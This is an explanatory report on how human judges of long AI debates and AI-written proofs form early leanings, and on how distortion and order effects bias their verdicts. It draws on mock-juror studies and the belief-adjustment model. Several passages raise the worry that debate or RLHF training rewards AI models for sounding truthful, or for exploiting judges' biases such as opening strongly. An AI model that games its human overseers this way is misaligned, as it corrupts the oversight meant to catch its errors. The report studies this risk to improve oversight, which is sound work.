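# Early leanings and order effects in human judges of long AI-generated arguments

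## The judge's task and where an early leaning can enter

AI systems now write arguments many pages long, and people have to decide whether to accept them. In an AI debate, two AI systems defend different answers to the same question, and a person reads both sides and decides which answer is right. In AI-assisted mathematics, a system writes a proof and a mathematician decides whether it is valid. In both cases the reading takes a long time, and the reader may settle on an answer in the first few minutes and interpret the rest to fit it. The decision may then depend on which argument came first.

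In this report, the *judge* is the person who decides which side of a debate is right, or whether a proof is valid. The *verdict* is the judge's final decision on the whole argument. The *transcript* is the full text of a debate in the order the judge reads it. A *step* is a part of an argument that a reader can judge on its own, such as a turn in a debate, a claim or a line of a proof.

### Why people judge AI arguments

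Human verdicts are used partly to train language models. Developers commonly adapt these models to human wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and those predictions become the reward in further training. If the scorers cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger, which grows as systems come to know more than the people who supervise them.

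Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed a remedy in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, with instructions such as to choose the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

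Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the person with a fast algorithm H, which takes the question q and the agents' statements and returns one bit. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob one reply y, Alice wins when she can find an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. More rounds add more layers to the formula, and with enough of them a fast judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which is believed to contain far more than the problems whose answers such a judge could check directly. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether one particular number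 is prime, so the judge has to do only a few sums and check that number.

H computes its bit from the finished transcript, though, whereas people form opinions partway through. Irving and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether human judges are good enough for the scheme to work.

Consistent errors in the verdicts matter more in training than in a single case, because the agents learn from them. If judges tend to side with whoever opens strongly, agents learn to open strongly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) raises the more general worry that training may reward models for exploiting features of an argument unrelated to its correctness. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect models that predict human verdicts to judge most debates. These models would learn the judges' consistent errors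 along with their good judgment.

Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. In Michael and colleagues' version, the adviser argues for the correct answer half of the time, and the judge can question the adviser. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with a single expert whom the judge cannot trust.

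Mathematicians judge AI-written proofs to establish whether the theorem has been proved. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and recruited 30 expert referees, at least two for each of the 39 solutions. Software that verifies formal proofs removes part of the work, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about a set of ten AI results. Reading proofs also takes effort, and according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the design of First Proof's third batch makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

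### A six-turn debate as the judge reads it

The following debate is invented. Its format is loosely based on a setup by Liu and colleagues, who had language models argue over the culprit in detective stories. Each side gives an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The judge reads the six turns in order and can decide only after the last.

A laboratory freezer warmed up one weekend and ruined the samples inside. One AI debater argues that a power cut caused the failure, and the other argues that someone left the door ajar. Both have read the building's records, but the judge knows only what the debaters report.

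In turn 1, the power-cut debater reports that the electricity failed for forty minutes at 02:10 on Saturday and that the freezer is eleven years old. In turn 2, the door debater reports that a temporary worker opened the freezer at 19:55 on Friday and that nobody entered the room again until Monday. In turn 3, the power-cut debater argues that the power cut was to blame because the temperature log shows a normal reading on Friday evening and a high one on Saturday morning, after the electricity failed. In turn 4, the door debater answers that the freezer has a backup battery, which carried it through two longer cuts earlier in the year. In turn 5, the power-cut debater replies that the battery has since missed a service. In turn 6, the door debater points out that the log takes a reading only every eight hours, here at 20:00 and 04:00, so the freezer could have begun to warm at 20:05, six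 hours before the power failed.

An *early leaning* is a tentative preference for one verdict that the judge forms before reading all the steps. In this transcript it could form at almost any point, or exist before turn 1, for instance in a judge whose own freezer once failed in a power cut. Irving and colleagues worried about such cases because people tend to evaluate arguments by what they already believe rather than by whether the logic holds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built prior beliefs into their experiment. Before showing participants any debate, they asked which of two statements they believed and how confidently, and they arranged for about half to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Michael and colleagues tried to keep prior beliefs out. Their judges decided questions about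 science fiction stories they had not read, and in 91% of the debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%.

An early leaning can next enter at turn 1, although that turn contains no argument. The time and duration it gives suggest a cause, so the judge weighs turn 2 against an idea they already hold. Turn 3 looks like the most dangerous point, because the log seems to settle the timing. The judge might then favor the door as the cause at turn 4 and switch back at turn 5.

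Such swings are not a fault in themselves, and debate depends on them. Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents arguing over a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may feel certain of Bali after Bob's proposal and of Alaska after Alice's objection. Each time, the judge lacks a fact that the next statement supplies, so the debate does not end when the judge feels ready to decide.

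A leaning does harm when it changes how the judge reads the next step. Suppose a judge already favours the power cut on reaching turn 6. A reader with no leaning would conclude that the log, the best evidence for the power cut, fits both stories equally well. The judge may dismiss the point as a quibble, since the log does still fit a power cut. *Distortion* is the amount by which a judge's rating of a step shifts toward the verdict the judge currently favours, compared with ratings by people who have no leaning. The comparison is needed because a judge who finds turn 6 weak may be right.

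The idea comes from Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo's research on mock jurors. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes the jurors in their experiments as "tilting information toward their early leader". *Understanding pretrial publicity*, by Hope, Memon and McGeorge, uses Carlson and Russo's term, "predecisional distortion", for jurors' biasing of new evidence toward the party currently in the lead instead of weighing it for what it proves.

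A procedure can reveal a judge's early leaning by asking for a *running credence*, the probability the judge gives to one answer, after each step or round, as Michael and colleagues did. Asking may also affect the judge. *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, by Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, distinguishes order effects from biases that arise because a person has made a judgment and not merely observed the information.

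### How a proof differs

In the freezer debate the steps add up, so a strong step can make up for a weak one elsewhere. In a proof, if one necessary inference fails, the others can't support the conclusion, however careful they are. If each line of a 100-line proof has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, all 100 lines are right only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). So a small misreading of one step can reverse the verdict on a proof, while in a debate about the weight of evidence the other steps may make up for it.

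Referees do soften the rule, failing a proof for a bad step only when they doubt the step can be repaired. In First Proof, referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to treat a mathematical gap as minor if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could repair it that they would not need to see the repair.

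A judge reading a proof may be tempted to assume early on that the whole proof is valid, and AI-written proofs may encourage this. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees kept finding solutions that treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments". A referee who has checked four careful pages has some reason to trust the fifth, even though it may contain the gap.

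Irving and colleagues wanted debate to have some of this strictness. In their game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. They foresaw that judges might resist this rule and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the other side had shown a lesser one to be misleading. They also saw that the rule fits badly when several pieces of weak evidence combine into a strong case, as with the freezer, and suggested that debaters in such cases state their confidence in each point.

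### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Worries about early leanings usually bundle together three claims:

1. Judges form a leaning early.
2. They read later steps in its light, so their ratings show distortion.
3. The final verdict therefore depends on the order of the steps.

The third claim concerns order effects. A *primacy effect* occurs when the same material moves the verdict more if it comes first, and a *recency effect* when it moves the verdict more if it comes last. The sections below test the three claims separately because they may not follow from one another. Even the direction of an order effect is uncertain. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) start from the finding that people resolve conflicting evidence by making it cohere. This can produce a *coherence shift*, in which a person changes their ratings of separate pieces of evidence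 so that they come to agree with one verdict. Early interpretations could then affect how people interpret later evidence and produce a primacy effect, but Engel, Glöckner and Timme argue that the same process could also end in a recency effect.

A numerical example shows how the claims differ. Suppose the freezer case rests on four independent steps. Two favour the power cut and deserve 3 points each, and two favour the door and deserve 5 and 4. Points for the power cut are positive, points for the door are negative, and the judge decides for the side the total favours. The sides alternate, either may go first, and the door side always leads with its 5-point step. The table gives the totals for four imaginary judges. Any distortion shifts a rating by one point.

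| Judge | Power-cut side first | Door side first |
|---|---|---|
| Rates every step accurately | −3, door | −3, door |
| Leans toward whichever side is ahead and distorts each later step | −2, door | −6, door |
| Favours the power cut from before the start to the end and distorts every step | +1, power cut | +1, power cut |
| Rates every step accurately but has forgotten the first by the end | −6, door | +2, power cut |

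The second judge has an early leaning and distorts every step after the first. When the power-cut side opens, the judge is at +3 and leans that way, and so gives the door's 5-point step only 4. The total drops to −1, the leaning flips, and the judge gives the next power-cut step 2 where it deserved 3. The judge now leans toward the power cut again and gives the last door step 3, so the total ends at −2. Order changes the margin but not the verdict, because the evidence for the door is strong enough to outweigh the distortion. If the evidence were closer, with the door's 5-point step deserving only 3, this judge would find for whichever side spoke first.

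The third judge is more worrying because distortion produces the wrong verdict in both orders, so an experimenter who swapped the speakers and compared verdicts would not notice a problem. The fourth judge shows a recency effect caused only by poor memory, without any leaning or distortion.

*Combined Anchoring* describes a preregistered experiment in which 475 German law students read sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defence. Both demands influenced their judgments, but the order made no difference. That result is compatible with students reading every item evenly, and also with students holding one leaning throughout. Liu and colleagues did find that speaking order affected human verdicts, but an order effect alone doesn't show whether the cause was distortion or forgetting.

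## How an early leaning changes the reading of later evidence

A juror does much the same job as the judge of an AI debate. Both receive a long series of items from two opposing sides, cannot investigate the matter independently, and should not decide until the end. Psychologists study how jurors do this in mock trials, in which volunteers read a court case and give a verdict. Experimenters can show many people the same evidence and ask for ratings along the way to check whether people lean early, and whether those who lean read the later evidence differently.

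### Rating each item as it arrives

In 2001 Carlson and Russo reported two experiments of this kind. In the first, according to Newswise, 126 students read a civil case and 122 read a criminal one. Everyone first watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, warning them against "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then read a packet containing the facts of the case, the opening arguments and the witnesses' sworn statements. As they read, they marked which party each item favoured, which verdict they were leaning toward and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end. They gave their final verdict without looking back. In the second experiment, 148 people from the jury pools of the Kenosha County courthouse in Wisconsin followed the same procedure.

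Researchers who use this method tell distortion from fair rating by asking a control group to rate the same items without a chance to form a leaning. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014) describes the usual calculation, which subtracts the control group's average rating of an item from the participant's rating. The difference counts as positive if it points toward the side the participant favoured just before rating the item, and as negative if it points the other way.

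In turn 6 of the freezer debate, the door debater points out the gaps in the temperature log. Suppose judges rate this turn from 1 (strongly favours the door) to 9 (strongly favours the power cut), and the control group's average is 4. A judge who leans toward the power cut and rates it 6 has a distortion of +2. A judge who leans toward the door and rates it 3 has a distortion of +1. Both distortions are positive because each rating is shifted from the control average toward the side the judge already favoured.

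Anyone measuring distortion on AI transcripts would need a carefully constructed control group, like the one Nurek and colleagues used in their study of British family doctors choosing between two diagnoses. The control doctors saw the same symptoms and test results, but in a scrambled order, mixed with unrelated items, and each attached to a different patient. The researchers never asked these doctors which diagnosis was more likely.

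Newswise reported that 75% of Carlson and Russo's students and 85% of the prospective jurors showed some distortion. If "some distortion" means an average score above zero, these figures are less striking than they look, because about half of the participants would score above zero by chance. The size of the distortion is more informative. The prospective jurors distorted about twice as much as the students, and distortion grew with confidence in the leading side. Nurek and colleagues found that the doctors also distorted the next item more when they thought the leading diagnosis was more likely.

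Carlson and Russo suggested that the prospective jurors, who were older, arrived with firmer beliefs and so became confident sooner. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat students' results as an upper limit for other readers.

A leaning can also come from outside the case. Hope and colleagues exposed some of their 116 jury-eligible students to negative publicity about the defendant before a mock trial. These students convicted more often than the others and distorted the testimony more, in the prosecution's favour. In the statistical analysis, the distortion accounted for the effect of the publicity on the verdicts. In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) found distortion in people to whom they had given a prior preference. They also found it in people who began with no preference and developed one during the task.

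The method gives stronger evidence that leanings change ratings than that people form leanings unprompted. Carlson and Russo's jurors had to name a leading side as they read, which may have produced some of the leanings.

### Rating the same evidence before and after

Holyoak and Simon developed a different method, which they published in 1999. It compares people's ratings with their own earlier ones. Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, a doctoral dissertation in psychology, describes how it works:

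1. Participants read short, unrelated vignettes about evidence and rate each one. For example, they might rate how likely it is that an eyewitness has identified the right person.
2. They read a trial in which the same evidence returns with names and details, and in which lawyers argue over it. They play a young judge who must wait for a veteran judge's opinion before deciding.
3. While they wait, they state which way they are leaning and rate the evidence again.
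4. They learn that the veteran judge will not be giving an opinion after all. They then decide the case and rate the evidence a last time.

In the vignettes, a person's rating of one item was largely unrelated to their rating of another. By the end, the ratings had shifted to fit one verdict, a change called the coherence shift. People who acquitted, for example, found the evidence of innocence more believable than before and the evidence of guilt less believable. Holyoak and Simon had made both sides of the case reasonably strong, and the verdicts split about evenly, yet nearly everyone chose one of the two highest levels of confidence.

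The shift had already appeared when participants stated a leaning, so they were not just justifying a decision they had made. It also appeared in a follow-up study in which Simon presented the task as a memory test and asked for no decision, which is better evidence that people lean without prompting.

But some of the shift may be sound reasoning. Suppose an eyewitness saw the culprit and picked out the defendant. The identification is then correct if and only if the defendant is guilty, so a participant persuaded of guilt by the other evidence should also become more confident in the identification. If the items of evidence are independent, how strongly the identification supports guilt should stay the same. Carlson and Russo came closer to measuring this when they asked which party an item favoured.

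Carbone also asked how strongly each item implied guilt or innocence. His other objection to the earlier experiments was that everyone had read the same arguments in the same order, and each argument had always favoured the same side. A participant who cares a great deal about motive might side with whichever party had the motive argument, regardless of any early leaning.

Carbone therefore randomised which items of evidence pointed to guilt. His 306 undergraduates read a murder case modelled on a real one in which DNA evidence later exonerated the convicted man. After rating the vignettes, each student read three items against the defendant and three in his favour. A polygraph test, for example, implicated the defendant for some students and cleared him for others. The students then stated a leaning and rated the six items from −7 (strongly implies not guilty) to +7 (strongly implies guilty).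 Next they read two ambiguous items, the defendant's phone records and a questionable alibi. After the verdict they rated everything again.

| Average rating | In the vignettes | During the trial | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main items, students who convicted | +0.47 | +1.50 | +1.85 |
| Six main items, students who acquitted | −0.76 | −1.51 | −1.46 |
| Two ambiguous items, students who convicted | +1.00 | +2.20 | +2.51 |
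| Two ambiguous items, students who acquitted | −0.55 | −0.84 | −1.00 |

The table leaves out 46 students whose verdict differed from their leaning, because Carbone analysed them separately. The ambiguous items are the best test of whether a leaning changes the reading of later evidence, because the students had stated a leaning before these items came up in the trial. Although both groups had read the same phone records and alibi, students who leaned toward guilt rated the ambiguous items +2.20, and students who leaned toward innocence rated them −0.84.

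This gap of about 3 points overstates the effect of the leaning. The two groups already differed by 1.55 points in the vignettes, before they saw the case, so roughly half of the gap was there from the start. Leaving out the 46 students who switched sides also widened the gap, because their reading of the new evidence went against their early leaning. Those who leaned toward innocence and then convicted had rated the ambiguous items +1.93, while those who leaned toward guilt and then acquitted had rated them only +0.33. If these students are put back into their original groups, the gap falls to about 2.3 points.

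The gap also grew mostly because students who convicted raised their ratings of the ambiguous items, by 1.2 points between the vignettes and the trial. Students who acquitted lowered theirs by only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Carbone also asked the students to recall the ratings they had given in the vignettes. For the six main items, those who convicted remembered an average of +1.66, which was much closer to the +1.85 they gave after the verdict than to the +0.47 they had actually given in the vignettes. Judges who are asked afterwards whether they kept an open mind could therefore sincerely say yes and be wrong.

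Carbone then repeated the study with practising public defenders and found no coherence shift, but he could recruit only nine, too few to rule one out. Eight of the nine judged the defendant not guilty, and their ratings of the main items favoured their verdict from the beginning, by 1.83 points in the initial vignettes and 2.10 points at the end. They also held extremely pro-defence attitudes on a standard questionnaire. Carbone suggests that lawyers who constantly question the prosecution's evidence may be less prone to shifting. The defenders may also have held the same leaning throughout, which a method that looks for change would not detect.

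### Separating the leaning from the person

The differences between Carbone's groups in the vignettes reflect a general problem. A juror who trusts the police may favour the prosecution after the first police witness and, because of that same trust, rate the second one highly. Against the control group's average, this juror would seem to distort the second witness's evidence, even if the leaning had no effect on how the juror read it.

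One solution is to measure each person's ratings twice. In their second study, Nurek and colleagues had the same doctors rate the items while making a diagnosis and under control conditions, a month apart. The results agreed with those of their first study, which had used a separate control group. DeKay's (2015) review, *Predecisional Information Distortion*, describes another check that he and his colleagues made. People choosing between two flats sometimes read identical descriptions of a feature of each flat. They rated the description more favourably when it belonged to the flat they preferred, which their general taste in interiors can't explain.

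Another solution is to assign the leaning at random. In a master's thesis, *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, Marshall (2015) varied whether the first item that mock jurors saw strongly favoured guilt or innocence. Compared with a control group's ratings, the jurors distorted later items toward the side that the first item favoured, whether or not Marshall told them which party had supplied the evidence. Judges in AI debate always know that each side is trying to persuade them, but such knowledge did not prevent distortion in Marshall's jurors.

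These experiments all give people two options to choose between, but a judge reading a proof may have only that proof to evaluate. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, tested whether distortion still occurs when people consider a single option, such as one product they might buy. In three experiments, people rated later information about the option in a way that fitted their first impression, and in two of the experiments the researchers had created that impression themselves. The researchers conclude that people distort information to keep their picture of an option coherent, even when they have no alternatives to compare.

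This makes distortion plausible in proof reading but doesn't establish it. A line of a proof either follows or does not, unlike a product's features, which can be more or less attractive. A first impression may therefore have less influence when a step is short and explicit. It has more room to matter when the author has skipped part of the reasoning and the reader must decide whether the gap is harmless.

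### How small tilts add up

The shifts in these experiments are modest. The students in Carbone's study typically moved by about one point on a 15-point scale, and the doctors in Nurek and colleagues' study moved by a similar amount on an 11-point scale. An error of this size on one item would rarely decide a case, but a judge reading a long transcript could make it many times.

An invented example shows how the errors could accumulate. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence would be if one side were right than if the other were. Suppose sides A and B in a debate each make three independent points. A's points have likelihood ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 in A's favour. B's first two points have ratios of 3 and 1.5 in B's favour, and B's last point has a ratio of 1, so it favours neither side. A judge who starts undecided should multiply the ratios on each side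 and compare the results.

A's points multiply to 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6, and B's multiply to 3 × 1.5 × 1 = 4.5. The odds on A are 3.6 to 4.5, or 0.8 to 1, giving A a probability of 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. The judge should narrowly decide for B.

Now suppose A presents all three points before B begins. A's first point puts A ahead, and the judge then tilts every later item toward A, raising A's later ratios by a fifth and lowering B's by a fifth.

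| Point | Accurate ratio | Ratio as the judge reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A's first | 2 | 2 |
| A's second | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| A's third | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| B's first | 3 | 2.4 |
| B's second | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B's third | 1 | 0.8 |
| Probability that A is right | 44% | 69% |

The judge now gives A's points a total of 5.18 and B's a total of 2.30, which makes the odds 2.25 to 1. A stays ahead the whole time, so the judge's reading always tilts toward A. B's worthless third point now has a ratio below 1, so it even counts as evidence for A. Carbone's students similarly read ambiguous items as support for the side they already favoured.

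If B presents all three of its points first and the judge tilts the rest toward B, the probability of A falls to 22%. So the same six points, distorted by the same amount, produce a confident verdict for either side.

Alternating turns would limit the damage in this example. If A opens and the sides then take turns, as in the freezer debate, B's strong first point outweighs A's even after the judge discounts it. The judge's leaning switches to B, and the judge ends at 35% for A. This assumes the judge distorts nothing when exactly undecided, as happens after A's second point. If B opens, the judge again ends at 22%. The judge decides for B either way, though too confidently.

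In practice, verdicts do not follow the ratings this closely. DeKay reports that when experimenters order information so that it favours one option at first, the share of people choosing that option typically changes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but most of that work concerns purchases and gambles. In Marshall's mock trial, the first item changed how jurors rated the later evidence but not their verdicts, and about 74% voted not guilty. Marshall suggests that a general reluctance to convict may have hidden an effect on verdicts.

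Verdicts can even move in the opposite direction from what the example predicts. Among Carbone's students who received no special instructions, 73% acquitted when the defence's evidence came second and 48% when it came first. This recency effect favoured the side that spoke last, even though the students as a whole had shifted their ratings toward their early leanings. Across all the students, the difference was smaller and less certain, at 67% and 59%. Engel, Glöckner and Timme's account allows for this combination, because it holds that coherence can end in a recency effect.

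### From mock jurors to judges of AI arguments

These numbers are hard to apply to AI transcripts, partly because the cases are short. Carbone's students finished everything, including the questionnaires, in about an hour. A debate or proof that takes all day to read might allow an early leaning to strengthen, or it might give the judge more chances to correct it.

The experimenters also usually made their cases closely balanced, which gives distortion the best chance of changing the verdict. But Marshall included items that strongly favoured one side, and jurors still distorted the evidence.

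Most participants had no training in weighing evidence, while a referee or a hired debate judge may have a great deal. Training seems to reduce distortion without removing it. Nurek and colleagues note that an earlier study of family doctors had found some of the lowest distortion on record, and that other researchers had found less distortion in auditors than in salespeople. The doctors in their own first study barely overrated evidence for the diagnosis they favoured, but underrated evidence for its rival by 0.89 points on average. A debate judge with the same habit would read the favoured side's arguments fairly but discount the other side's rebuttals, which debate depends on.

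Efforts to reduce distortion have had mixed results. Carlson and Russo's participants distorted the evidence even though they had just watched a video warning against hasty opinions. DeKay reports that paying people for accuracy does not remove distortion either. Carbone had some students act as devil's advocate and write down the flaws in each piece of evidence. They listed more than seven flaws on average, but their ratings shifted as much as everyone else's. Simon roughly halved the coherence shift by asking people, shortly before the final decision, to consider that the other side might be right. DeKay mentions a consumer experiment in which distortion disappeared when people studied the options' attributes in detail before starting to choose.

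Researchers disagree about whether distortion always needs reducing. DeKay argues that it can make decisions quicker and easier, and that the decisions may be good enough if the early information is reliable, as when someone choosing a film first hears from a friend with similar tastes. In simulations he cites, coherence-based choices often came close to those a rational procedure would make. This defence applies poorly to debate, because the opening comes from an advocate who chose it to win. If the two sides speak first equally often, that advocate is arguing for the wrong answer in half of the openings.

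## When the first argument counts for more and when the last one does

Carbone's students acquitted more often when the defence spoke last, and several experimenters who varied the order of evidence in mock trials also found an advantage for the side that went last. Others found an advantage for the side that went first, as we would expect if a leaning always worked as it does in the likelihood-ratio example. Part of the disagreement seems to arise because some experimenters ask for a judgment once at the end and others ask again after every item.

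### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which many later studies of order effects have tested. It describes a person who holds a belief about a claim, takes in one item of evidence and adjusts the belief before going on to the next. The belief, S, runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). After item k it becomes:

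Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ(sₖ − R)

Sₖ₋₁ is the person's belief before the item, sₖ is the strength they see in the item, and wₖ is the weight they give it. The reference point R depends on how they treat the items. If they treat each item as being for or against the claim, R is 0 and sₖ runs from −1 to +1. If they treat the items as estimates to be averaged, R is their current belief, so each new item moves the belief toward its own value.

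The weight wₖ that a person gives to the k-th piece of evidence depends on Sₖ₋₁, how strongly they believed the claim before seeing it. For evidence against the claim, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁, and for evidence in its favour, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁). The constants α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Evidence against a claim therefore lowers belief most when the person is confident in the claim, and evidence in favour raises it most when the person doubts it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

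Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, with α and β both equal to 1, and reads one item of strength +0.4 and one of strength −0.4. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and then falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. In both orders, the judge ends on the side of 0.5 that the last item supports.

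The gap of 0.16 is the product of the two strengths, 0.4 × 0.4, and would be the same from any starting belief. The recency effect should therefore be large for two strong opposing arguments and very small for two weak ones. Two arguments for the same side should produce no recency effect. For instance, arguments with strengths of +0.4 and +0.2 move the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.76 in either order.

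Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues tested these predictions in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993). They found recency effects when the items conflicted, and larger ones when the items differed more in value. The effects persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence. But one result went against the model. When the same people judged several combinations of items, the difference in value between two items mattered most, even if both pointed the same way. This could happen if people average the items, because a weak supporting point, such as a minor one at the end of a debater's case, would then lower a belief that a strong one had raised.

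Practice with the evidence doesn't seem to help much either. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three experiments in which participants classified planes as hostile or commercial by route and ID, with feedback on each trial. Their beliefs still generally matched the model's predictions.

### Why order shouldn't matter to a Bayesian judge

A judge who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each item. An item that raises the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.7 has a ratio of 7 to 3, and an equally strong unfavourable item has a ratio of 3 to 7. The two ratios multiply to 1, so the judge ends at 0.5 in either order. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the unfavourable item lowers a belief of 0.7 by 0.28 instead of the 0.2 that Bayes' rule gives, and this overshoot produces the recency effect.

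That calculation assumes that each ratio is fixed and independent of the other. In a debate, the strength of one turn often depends on another. In the freezer debate, the remark that the temperature log takes a reading only every eight hours means little to a judge who has never heard of the log. If the judge weighs each turn in light of everything read so far, order changes how much the probability moves at each turn but not the final probability. As Wojciechowski and colleagues point out, the probability of guilt given two pieces of evidence is the same whichever the court heard first.

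There are two possible exceptions. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) derives order effects from a Bayesian model of a person who believes beforehand that two questions are correlated. However, that model is about people answering different questions in turn, while a debate judge answers the same question throughout. The order might also be evidence in itself, for example if a debater held back a claim until the opponent could no longer reply. Wojciechowski and colleagues regard this kind of explanation as after the fact, because the theory does not predict whether primacy, recency or neither will occur.

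### Length, complexity and response mode

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency only in some cases, depending on how many items there are, how complex the task is, and whether the person gives a *step-by-step judgment*, revising an answer to the whole question after each item, or an *end-of-sequence judgment*, answering once after reading everything.

| Kind of task | One judgment at the end | A judgment after each item |
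|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Primacy | Recency |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull toward primacy | Pull toward primacy |

In a short, simple task, a person who answers only at the end can keep the first item as an anchor and make one adjustment for the rest. If that adjustment is too small, the first item has too much influence. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, describe why Hogarth and Einhorn expected the last item to count for more in complex tasks. Combining many items at the end puts a heavy load on memory, so people adjust step by step even if nobody asks them to, and the most recent item is the easiest to recall. In a long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected each new item to matter less as the earlier evidence accumulated.

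An AI-written transcript is complex by their definition because it contains a lot of information on an unfamiliar subject. Its length is harder to classify. The six turns of the freezer debate are a short series, so the model predicts recency with either way of asking. Qiao and Lagnado classify even a case with eight items as short. A proof of a hundred lines or a debate with dozens of claims falls in the bottom row of the table, where the model predicts a pull toward primacy.

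A transcript could move from one row to another depending on how the judge groups the material. A judge who reads forty claims and then sums up each side's case as a whole has two items to combine, and the model again predicts recency. The prediction for long transcripts is therefore weak, and the relevant mock trials used no more than about a dozen items.

### A theft case in three orders

In the United States the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument, whereas in Germany the defendant has the last word. Engel and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether this difference could affect verdicts.

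Participants judged a case that Simon and his colleagues had developed. A company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the access code, an eyewitness was confident of having seen Hans at the scene, and someone saw a car there of the same uncommon type that Hans drives. In his favour, someone saw him soon after the theft in a place that would have been hard to reach in that time. Participants read each item once on a screen, could not go back, and had to apply the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They then gave a verdict and estimated the probability that Hans was guilty.

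In the first experiment, 221 people read either all the incriminating evidence and then the exonerating evidence, or a mixture of the two throughout. Those who read the incriminating evidence first thought Hans less likely to be guilty, by about 12 percentage points among participants who had not stated a leaning. They also convicted less often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

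The second experiment had 332 participants and added a third order, with all the exonerating evidence first. Compared with the mixed order, guilty verdicts were roughly 10 percentage points less common when the incriminating evidence came first and almost 15 points more common when it came last. The difference between incriminating evidence first and last was far too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between incriminating evidence first and the mixed order was only marginally significant.

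In both experiments, about half of the participants also had to say halfway through which verdict they leaned toward. The question made no reliable difference to verdicts or estimates in any order. Engel and colleagues had expected it to strengthen early interpretations and so favour the side that came first.

For the people who did state a leaning, a statistical model of the second experiment gives the following values.

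| Order of evidence | Leaned toward guilt halfway | Final estimate of guilt | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating first | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The leanings run opposite to the verdicts. People who had read only incriminating evidence by halfway leaned most toward guilt but convicted least. Engel and colleagues conclude that participants correct for having read one-sided material, and they regard this as good news for courts that require a provisional view of the evidence. But the figures do not show deliberate correction, because a judge who followed the belief-adjustment model and gave the latest items too much weight would produce the same reversal.

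People's leanings may have persisted despite the reversal. At the same stage and in the same order, people who leaned toward guilt gave a final estimate about 24 points higher than people who leaned toward innocence. Some of this gap may come from people's general attitudes rather than the leaning, as with the juror who trusts the police.

Both experiments also produced a coherence shift. Between the vignettes and the end of the case, participants moved their ratings toward their verdict by an average of 4% of the scale in the first experiment and 5% in the second. They gave the later ratings only after deciding, so the ratings cannot show how much of the shift happened while they were reading.

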